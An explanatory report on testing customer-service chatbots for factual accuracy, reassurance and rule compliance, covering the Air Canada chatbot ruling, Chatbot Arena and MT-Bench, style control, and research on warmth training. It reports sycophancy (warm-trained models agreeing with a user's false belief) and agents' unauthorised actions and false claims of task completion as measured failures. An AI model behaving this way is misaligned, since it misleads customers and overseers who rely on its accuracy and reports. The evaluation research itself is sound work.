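# Testing chatbots on accuracy, reassurance and compliance together: the limits of general benchmarks and the proposed alternatives

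## What a customer-facing reply has to do, and how chatbots are usually scored

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers an organisation's customers in ordinary language, usually through a text box on a website or in an app. Older chatbots pick from replies that staff wrote in advance. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from a huge body of existing text. They write each reply from scratch, which makes them harder to test. A reply often has to get the facts right, treat a worried or angry person well and follow the organisation's rules, all in the same conversation. The best-known chatbot tests use a looser standard, which is how good a reply seems overall.

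### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered a chatbot reply that met some of these demands and failed another. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

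Moffatt bought the outbound ticket that day for $794.98 and the return ticket five days later for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and was still writing to the airline in February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link.

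Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The right answer was one click away, but Air Canada could not explain why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, reasonable care and carelessly gave inaccurate information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it.

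For the damages he worked out what the two flights would have cost at $380 each plus taxes and charges, which came to $979.48, and subtracted this from a price paid of $1,630.36. The difference was $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (The two fares in the decision actually add up to $1,640.36, so the award looks ten dollars short.)

The chatbot's reply was polite, answered the question, gave a deadline and named the right form. Someone reading it without the policy page open would have had little reason to mark it down, and Moffatt, who had money at stake, saw nothing wrong with it either.

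### Three demands and how to check them

Factual correctness means that the statements in a reply agree with the record, such as the fare policy in force, the customer's booking or the balance of an account. A tester checks this by looking up the record. The check is simple in principle, but it assumes there is only one record, and Air Canada's website held two conflicting versions of the rule. A tester there would first have had to find out which one the airline meant to honour.

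Reassurance means that the reply suits the state the customer is in. A bereaved traveller may need acknowledgement of the death and a clear account of what happens next, while a person locked out of a bank account may only want to hear that the money is safe. The only evidence of reassurance is the customer's reaction, and the same condolence can comfort one customer and irritate another. The reaction also depends on when the customer is asked. Moffatt acted on the chatbot's advice in November and was in dispute with the airline over it by February, so a satisfaction survey might have given different results in those two months.

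Compliance means that the reply and the steps around it follow the written rules set by the organisation or by law. A tester compares the conversation with those rules, checking, for example, whether the assistant confirmed the customer's identity before opening the booking and gave the required notice. Checking other rules, such as a duty to treat vulnerable customers fairly, takes more judgement.

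These demands sometimes overlap. In Moffatt's case, accuracy was a legal duty, so the false statement also broke the law. For testing, it is simpler to count a false statement once, as a factual error, and to reserve compliance for the steps, notices and limits that a rule adds. A composite demand is a request that requires a reply to be factually correct, suitably reassuring and compliant with the rules in the same conversation.

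Customer service researchers have long known that no single number covers all this. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) reviewed 122 studies of how to evaluate chatbots that carry out a task for the user. They write that customers want a quick response and correct information, expect friendly and often human-like help, and form an opinion of the company from the conversation. Braggaar and colleagues warn that qualities such as assurance and civility are hard to capture in any one measure. The review sorts the qualities that researchers have measured into six groups: understanding the user's language, the quality of the chatbot's utterances, performance and efficiency, task success, usability, and user experience.

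The first two demands fit easily into that scheme, but compliance has no heading of its own. One likely reason is that Braggaar and colleagues searched the databases in December 2021, when customer-service chatbots mostly gave scripted replies. An organisation can have a lawyer read scripted replies before any customer does, but when a model writes the replies itself, that check has to be done on the finished conversation.

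### An invented refund case

An invented case illustrates the differences. A traveller has flown to her father's funeral at full fare. A week later she writes to the airline's assistant to ask for the bereavement fare, as Moffatt did. This airline's policy clearly rules out bereavement fares after travel, and the record contains no other version of it. Under two written rules, the assistant must check the customer's identity before it discusses her booking, and must tell her how to complain when it refuses a refund.

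Four assistants answer her, and all four check her identity. A tester scores each reply on facts, tone and rules. The tone score measures reassurance and can be anything from 0 to 1. Facts and rules each score either 0 or 1, so a reply that checks her identity but leaves out one required notice still gets 0 on rules.

| Reply | What the assistant does | Facts | Tone | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
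| A | Offers condolences, tells her she can claim within 90 days, explains how to complain if the claim fails | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | States in two lines that the fare does not apply after travel and gives the complaints address | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | Offers condolences, explains gently why the fare does not apply, leaves out the complaint route | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Offers condolences, explains why the fare does not apply, gives the complaint route | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

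D scores a little lower on tone because the formal notice is awkward next to the condolences. The numbers are made up, but this sort of trade-off is easy to imagine in practice, because a compulsory paragraph about complaints is rarely comforting.

A reader can see B's coldness from the reply alone, but needs the fare policy to spot the fault in A and the rule about complaints to spot the fault in C. C's fault is also an omission, which is harder to notice than a mistake. The traveller has neither the policy nor the rule, and on the day she would probably be happiest with A.

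### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The two standard designs for scoring chatbots both date from 2023, and both addressed a shortcoming of earlier benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing models). Those benchmarks relied mainly on questions with short, checkable answers, as in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that scores on such exams hardly differed between a raw model and the version built from it that users strongly preferred. The new designs therefore measured preference directly.

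MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge of science and technology, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns. In one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The second turn tests whether the model can build on the conversation so far and follow a new instruction.

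Most of these tasks have no single right answer that a simple program could check, so the grader is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's replies. Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to use one: it can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or do either with a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time when used as a judge, about as often as two humans matched each other. This is good evidence that an LLM judge can stand in for a human voter, but it doesn't show whether the voter is right.

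The paper's opening example happens to illustrate the gap. Two models explain how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. One repeats itself without adding anything useful. The other gives three clear examples, and GPT-4 prefers it and calls it accurate, which is a fair choice between the two. But the first of those examples is that the purchases might raise the interest on mortgages and car loans, when buying bonds usually pushes interest rates down. The error hardly matters for ranking two chatbots, but it would matter to a bank's customer deciding when to take out a mortgage.

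*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) replaced both the fixed questions and the automated grader with the public. It launched in May 2023 as a website where anyone could enter any prompt. Two anonymous models answer the prompt side by side, and the site reveals their names only after the user votes for the better answer. This is a preference vote, so the voter need not give a reason or apply any criterion.

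To turn votes into a ranking, the site at first used the Elo system from chess. Each model has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a contest between them. If the ratings are R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each vote the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. A June 2023 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face (2023), a site for sharing models and data, lists GPT-4 at 1227 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 at 1130. A gap of 97 points means that GPT-4 should win about 64% of their contests, leaving ties aside. Because these ratings change with every vote, they depend partly on the order of the votes. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research group behind the leaderboard, switched to the Bradley–Terry model, as its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. This method keeps the same kind of curve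 but treats each chatbot's strength as fixed and finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes at once. The ratings became much steadier, with more precise margins of error.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) put the two designs side by side in June 2023, listing each model's Arena rating, based on 42,000 votes in all, with its MT-Bench score and MMLU result. GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in that table, which left little room for later models to stand out. Arena (2026) now lists rankings on its website for text, agents, web development, images, video, documents and search, but does not include MT-Bench.

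Chatbot Arena has grown into a company, called Arena since January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had collected more than 82 million votes by the end of June. Arena still ranks text models by votes, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists models added in late October. The company has also begun to measure conduct. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) based on behavioural signals such as file downloads, retries and signs of a user's disapproval. In October it added an Alignment Index based on signs of failure such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. These measures are closer than votes to a customer-service department's concerns, but they are still general. An unauthorised action in a coding session has little bearing on whether an airline's assistant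 will give the complaint notice.

To find that out, an organisation has to test its own assistant on its own cases, and two further tools make this practical. A simulated customer is a language model that plays the customer in the test, working from a private brief. In the refund case, the brief might include a booking number, the date of the funeral and an instruction to ask once more after a refusal. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or an LLM judge uses to grade the reply. One criterion might be "explains how to complain". Both tools and the judge can introduce errors. A rubric also covers only what its writer thought to include, so if nobody lists the complaint notice, reply C gets full marks.

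## Why preference votes and overall grades miss the three demands

A high place in Chatbot Arena or a high grade on MT-Bench is evidence that a model writes clearly and responds to what the user asked, so a company that wants a customer-service assistant might sensibly start with models that do well on them. But these results are poor evidence that a model will quote a refund policy correctly and give a grieving customer the notice that the rules require, because most test prompts contain no rules to follow. Voters also cannot see the errors that matter most to the company, and length, formatting and tone affect their votes. Finally, a single vote or grade does not show which demand a reply failed.

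### Prompts without rules or records

To follow a refund policy, an assistant needs the policy, the customer's record and a list of required steps. Chatbot Arena prompts seldom include any of these. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted by topic the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and users picked a winner between the two models' replies to 79% of them. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".

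Arena topics include travel and shopping, but a question about bereavement fares can only be about airlines in general, because the models have no booking to look up and no particular airline's policy to apply. MT-Bench's fixed questions also come without customer records or a specific company's policy.

A user could paste a fare policy into an arena prompt, tell both models to follow it, and check the replies against it before voting. This would be a real improvement, but the models would still have no booking system to consult and no customer's identity to verify. The result would also be one vote among millions on other subjects.

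Arenas are also unlikely to publish genuine service conversations. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the arena of that name, which the French government opened to the public in October 2024 to collect prompts and votes in French. A language model screens each conversation for personal data before release. If it finds any, the operators leave out the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of the total. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it would probably exclude a claim for a bereavement fare, which consists largely of personal data such as a name, a booking number and a relative's death.

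### Errors a voter cannot see

In the invented refund case, reply A is kind but false, B is correct but cold, C lacks the complaint notice, and D meets all three demands. Suppose a voter who hasn't seen the policy or the rules compares the replies in pairs. The voter prefers the reply with better news or, if the news is the same, the warmer reply.

| Pair | Winner | What the voter can notice | What the voter misses |
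|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B is curt, and the replies contradict each other | A's promise is false |
| A and C | A | The replies contradict each other | A's promise is false, and C omits a required notice |
| A and D | A | The replies contradict each other | A's promise is false |
| B and C | C | B is curt | C omits a required notice |
| B and D | D | B is curt | Nothing |
| C and D | C | D's notice interrupts the condolences | The rules require that notice |

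Reply A gets three votes, C two, D one and B none. Only reply D meets all three demands, and it finishes third.

The side-by-side layout helps a little. When one reply offers a refund and the other refuses it, an attentive voter will realise that one of them must be wrong, though not which. But when a reply leaves out something required, the comparison doesn't show that this is an error. A voter who sees a complaints address in one of replies C and D but not the other may well think the shorter version more tactful.

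Jung and colleagues measured how well voters judge replies that are plainly right or wrong. They took maths prompts with a definite answer, had two language models grade the replies, and kept the 2,143 cases in which both graders agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. They went wrong on problems with complex formulas or exact calculations, such as discount rates and taxes, which a billing assistant also has to work out. Where both replies were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. The graders may have made mistakes too, so the 74% is approximate. Voters would probably do worse on an airline's fare policy, because they can't see the policy when they vote, whereas they could have checked many of the maths answers with a calculator.

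An LLM judge needs the record as much as a human voter does. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, even though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own answer before grading reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then showing it that solution as a reference, reduced them to 3.

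Today's judges are much stronger at maths and would need less help with the sums. They would still need to be told the fare policy, because an airline could choose to accept or refuse claims made after travel, and even a very capable judge cannot work out by reasoning which it chose.

### The Bradley–Terry model and style control

Length, formatting and tone are visible to every voter. To estimate how much they matter, researchers have extended the statistical model that turns votes into rankings, the Bradley–Terry model. In its basic form, the chance that model i beats model j is

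P(i beats j) = σ(β_i − β_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

β_i and β_j are the strengths of the two models, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the strengths are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger model about a 73% chance. Only the gaps between strengths affect the predictions, so the operators can choose a convenient scale. Multiplying β by 400/ln 10, or about 174, gives the familiar ratings.

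LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), added the style of the two replies to this formula:

P(i beats j) = σ(β_i − β_j + γ_1 z_1 + ... + γ_S z_S).

S is the number of style features. Each z measures how far the two replies differ on one feature, and the matching γ measures how strongly votes follow that difference. LMSYS used length, headings, bold text and lists as its four features. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two replies' values by the sum of those values, so a gap of 20 units of text counts as large between 20 and 40 but almost nothing between 500 and 520. It then put all the features on a common scale. The resulting strengths estimate how the models would compare if their replies had the same style. LMSYS called the method style control.

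The adjustment can reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, model P usually writes short replies, model Q usually writes long ones, and the two are compared 200 times.

| Contests | Votes | Q wins | P wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q's reply is much longer | 160 | 96 | 64 |
| The replies are about the same length | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| All contests | 200 | 112 | 88 |

Without a style term, the gap β_Q − β_P is ln(112/88) = 0.24, so Q leads by about 42 rating points. The style variable z is 1 when Q's reply is much longer and 0 when the lengths are similar. In the second row z is 0, so the votes give the adjusted gap directly as ln(16/24) = −0.41. P now leads by about 70 points, although no vote has changed. In the first row, the gap and the length term must add up to ln(96/64) = 0.41, so γ is 0.81.

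The reversal depends entirely on the 40 contests with replies of similar length. If Q had always written more, the data could not have separated a preference for Q from a preference for long replies. And if Q's longer replies won because they answered more of the question, the adjustment removed credit that Q deserved.

In the real votes, length mattered far more than the other three features, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with at most 0.031. A difference in length of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) went with about 28% higher odds of winning, where odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from sixth place to eleventh, while Anthropic's larger Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. LMSYS pointed out that it had only observed votes and had not run an experiment. Setting out the reasoning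 step by step, for example, may make a reply both longer and better.

The effect of length also varies with the task. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to 30,000 contests about images. The length coefficient was 0.46 for caption requests and 0.19 for homework questions, so length had more influence where there was no answer to check.

Tone has had less attention than length. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and added a control for sentiment alongside the one for style.

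### What won votes in the French arena

The most detailed recent evidence on style comes from the compar:IA arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes on French-language conversations in which the user had picked a winner. One of the three works for the arena. For each vote, they reconstructed only the text the user had seen up to that moment. Their main analysis of formatting covered 116 models. A fuller analysis added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, and used the 127,092 contests for which all these measurements were available.

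Bold text was the formatting feature most strongly associated with winning, but the association weakened as the researchers controlled for other factors. When bold was the only style feature in the model, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% once the model included headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% once it also included length and language. Replies with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and full of lists, so testing bold alone partly measures the effects of those features. An 11% rise in odds would raise an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%.

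Length itself was associated with 8% higher odds, and varied vocabulary with 17% higher odds. The vocabulary measure counts the different words in each stretch of 50, so that long replies do not score lower simply for repeating common words. Neither readability nor average sentence length made much difference.

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the fuller analysis, it was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when users voted after one exchange, and 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that headings and bold text guide voters who have little else to judge by. This might be encouraging for customer service, where conversations often take several turns. However, users chose whether to continue, so the difference may come from the kinds of people and questions involved.

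The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large, which formats heavily, from 3rd place to 24th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The live leaderboard uses different votes and applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first there with style control and 47th without it.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusting for formatting made the ranking more accurate by comparing the raw and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks of ability that do not use votes. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.717 before adjustment and 0.703 after. These differences were small enough to be chance, so the comparison does not show that either ranking is more accurate, although a reader who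 expects GPT-5.3 to be the better model may find the adjusted one more believable. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings and running an experiment that varies the formatting while keeping the content the same.

In a service reply, putting a claim deadline in bold may help a distressed customer. But if the deadline is wrong, as it was in Moffatt's case, the bold text makes the customer more likely to act on the mistake.

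### Private testing and the choice of a winner

These preferences matter more if developers use votes to choose between versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, 243 models and 42 developers, and found that some developers had tested many versions under hidden names before publishing one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release in 2025, and Google had 10 on the site in the first three months of that year. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models in the arena and thought the site showed one of them too rarely.

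The statistical objection is that a measured score is partly skill and partly luck, so whoever publishes the highest of several scores tends to publish the luckiest as well. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

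The paper also reports that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while those from the small developer Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. Google had received an estimated 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. The large developers therefore have more prompts and votes to learn from.

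To test how much arena data might help, Singh and colleagues trained a model with different shares of it. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, which uses arena-style prompts and an LLM judge to grade the answers. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, while performance on other tasks improved much less.

Arena, the company that now runs the site, disputed much of this. Its main points were:

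- Private testing was open to every developer, under rules that had been public since March 2024.
- The simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived.
- The scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.
- The site showed the best models more often in order to give users a better experience.
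- ArenaHard has 500 prompts and no human voters, so a gain there does not show a gain in Chatbot Arena.

Arena also promised to label retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

Arena seems right that luck alone adds little to a score. The two identical copies' scores had margins of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, publishing the higher of two such scores would add about six points on average. Larger gains require versions that really differ, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is good.

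That argument assumes that the version voters like best is the best one, which a customer-service department should question. Suppose one version tends to promise refunds too readily, as reply A does, and another always includes the complaint notice. Voters who had not seen the policy would probably favour the first, and a developer who went by their votes would choose it too. New votes would not correct this, because the new voters would not have seen the policy either.

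### One grade for three demands

Even a fully informed grader loses information by giving a single grade. Suppose an expert has the fare policy and both written rules, and takes three points off ten for any serious fault. A, B and C all get 7. The airline would have to correct its fare information to fix A, rewrite its instructions about tone to fix B, and make the notice a compulsory step to fix C, but it can't tell from the grades which change to make.

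A vote between B and C has a similar problem, because the site records which reply a voter chose but not why. An informed voter has to decide whether coldness is worse than a missing notice, and a lawyer and a bereavement counsellor might well choose differently. If their votes cancel out, the two replies look equally good, although each fails a different demand.

When Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, they acknowledged that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure of helpfulness. They suggested that later work should separate these qualities, and said that they had largely neglected safety.

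Grading qualities separately does not guarantee that graders will agree. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students rated answers to broad questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" on thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Across four pairs of models and five qualities, the highest of the 20 agreement scores was 27, and five were below zero.

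This study was very small, but it suggests that graders need something to check replies against, as well as a new heading on the grading form. Two graders with the airline's rules should agree on whether a reply included the complaint route, though they may still disagree about whether it was kind.

### What arenas claim, and how they work now

Arena operators do not usually claim to measure correctness or compliance. Termignon and colleagues write that the compar:IA leaderboard reflects users' relative preferences, not performance on particular tasks, and call its positions "indicative rather than definitive". Arena argues, reasonably, that understanding human preference is a critical part of evaluating systems made for people to use. A company that picks its service assistant from an overall ranking assumes the votes measure more than compar:IA's operators claim.

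Votes are also less random than the votes between greetings might suggest. Chou and colleagues had doctoral students judge a sample of contests about images. Excluding ties, ordinary users agreed with these experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. The experts' votes also produced a ranking close to the public one. This is good evidence that the public votes capture a preference other people share, but it does not show that the preferred replies were correct, because the experts were also giving their preferences.

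The case for letting style influence votes is stronger. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models which use more formatting tend to rank higher, as one would expect if better models organise their replies better. In customer service there is even more reason to count style, because tone is a large part of reassurance. Adjusting votes to remove the effect of warmth would discard one of the three things the company wants to know. The company needs to measure warmth separately, so that a kind tone cannot make up for false information.

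Rankings by category solve part of the problem. Jung and colleagues found that the ranking for data processing and analysis correlated at only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for that category. When the researchers asked a language model to explain these wins, it mostly cited correctness and precision. They also built an interface that lets people choose and weight the topics that matter to them. An airline could use it to count travel questions and ignore programming. The resulting ranking would be based on more relevant prompts, but the voters would still never have seen the airline's fare policy.

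Zilinskas and colleagues took leaderboard data from Arena in July 2026, including both raw and style-controlled rankings, overall and for French. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

Arena also launched an automated version of the vote, AutoEvals, on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. It ranks models using reward models, which are programs trained on millions of Arena users' preferences to predict which reply people will prefer. The method avoids the wait for new votes, but it is likely to repeat the voters' oversights. If voters tended to prefer replies like A because they could not see the policy, a program that predicts their choices accurately will also rank such replies higher.

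Arena divided its ranking of agents into six indexes in November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements. This helps with the problem of one grade for several demands, because readers can see more of where an agent does well or badly, but the tasks still come from the site's own users.

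## Whether warmth costs accuracy, and why separate tests cannot settle it

A company that distrusts a single grade could instead test models separately on factual questions and emotional messages, and pick one that does well on both. Neither test would cover the hardest case, a customer who is upset and also needs a fact. If a model answers 90% of the factual questions correctly and replies suitably to 90% of the emotional messages, and both rates hold for these customers, between 80% and 90% of its replies to them will be both correct and suitable. The share is 90% if the two kinds of failure always occur in the same replies, and 80% if they never do. For success rates a and b, the share is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of the two.

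But the rates may not hold when users are upset, because the factual test included no messages from upset users. If distress in a message lowers accuracy to 75%, the share of replies that get both right drops to between 65% and 75%, and neither test would show the drop.

Such a drop could come from the customer's emotion or from the company's efforts to make the assistant warm. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and they disagree about the second.

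### Training models to be warm

The dispute began with *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version with an extra control and a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

The researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

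The researchers tested accuracy with four sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA comes from medical exams. The fourth set consists of 125 prompts from the MASK benchmark inviting the model to promote conspiracy theories. They also added sentences to the questions. Some conveyed an emotion, a relationship with the model or the stakes. Others stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

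The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models did worse on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. (The abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four.) The gap between warm and original models depended on what the user had added:

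| Message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 in one analysis, 6.8 in another |
| Question with an emotion | 8.87 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy is agreeing with what a user believes, whether or not it is true. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the original model corrects the mistake while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. A false belief widened the gap between the two models by about four points, and adding an emotion widened it by only one more. This matters for customer service, where people often write in with a wrong idea of what they are owed. For example, an assistant may have to either correct or accept a traveller's mistaken belief that she has 90 days to claim.

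Standard tests would not have shown most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth caused the errors. They trained some models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The 2025 version of the paper did this with Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, and the journal version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The difference between cold and warm models was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

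This is good evidence that the conversations alone did not cause the damage, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers had to train the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one, with a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 instead of 0.25, and gentler training may do less harm whatever the tone. The researchers also acknowledge that warmth is not the only difference between cold and warm replies. If the cold replies' conciseness improves accuracy, it could have hidden some harm from the training itself.

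### The same conversations without the warmth

In October 2026 came a direct reply from Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argued that the 2025 study lacked the most obvious control, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies left as they were. Let O be the original model's accuracy, N its accuracy after training on the unchanged conversations, and W its accuracy after training on the warm versions. Then

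W − O = (N − O) + (W − N).

The first bracket is the effect of training on those conversations at all, and the second is the effect of making them warm. Ibrahim and colleagues measured W − O. Shi and colleagues also measured N, using 15,870 conversations from the same public source and three models with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model. (The last is built on Qwen3-8B, so the three model families overlap.)

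The table below shows their results on the four benchmarks that both studies used. Each cell gives the scores in the order O, N, W, and higher is better.

| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.66, 0.64, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.49, 0.35, 0.44 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.74, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.82, 0.73, 0.76 | 0.73, 0.70, 0.71 |
| MASK | 0.50, 0.34, 0.42 | 0.31, 0.63, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.42, 0.57 |
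| MedQA | 0.59, 0.57, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.58, 0.59 |

Llama lost 0.09 on TruthfulQA with or without the warm rewriting. Without the middle figure, warmth would have appeared to cause a loss that came from the training itself. Across the 12 comparisons, the warm version beat the unchanged one in seven, lost in four and tied in one. The abstract concludes, "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." Distribution shift here means a mismatch between the training material, in this case long casual chats, and the short factual tasks the model is tested on.

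The table supports that claim for these models and tests, but none of the questions in this comparison came with an added emotion or a false belief about the answer, the conditions in which Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effects. There was a separate sycophancy test, but it asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, and the original Llama resisted the user's view only 3.7% of the time, so warmth could hardly have lowered that score.

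The question formats also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. A model that has to pick a letter has little opportunity to soften an unwelcome fact, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found little harm from warmth on multiple-choice questions.

Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily than the Oxford team did. Counting repeats, they used about five times as many conversations, and their learning rate was twice the one used for the Oxford team's open models. This probably damaged the models' general abilities more, which would make the effect of warmth harder to see. They did not train a cold version, so their experiment does not explain why cold models in the earlier study kept their accuracy.

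### Matching the tone to the task

If mismatched training material is the problem, better-matched material should reduce the damage. Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of the benchmarks they used for testing or from closely related sources. GPT-4o wrote one set of replies that were all warm and another, which they call adaptive, whose tone depended on the subject: direct for maths, logic and law, firm for questions that can lead a model to agree with a mistake, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

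The general damage did shrink. Llama lost 0.14 on GSM8K after training on the unchanged conversations, but only 0.01 after training on the new warm set. However, the new set included 900 GSM8K training problems, so practice may explain part of the difference.

The MASK results are harder to reconcile with the claim that warmth is not the root cause. In this study, MASK compares what a model writes under pressure with what it states when asked directly, as a measure of whether it is honest about its own beliefs. These are the changes from the original models after the matched training:

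| Model | Warm everywhere | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | −0.09 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek | −0.13 | −0.06 |

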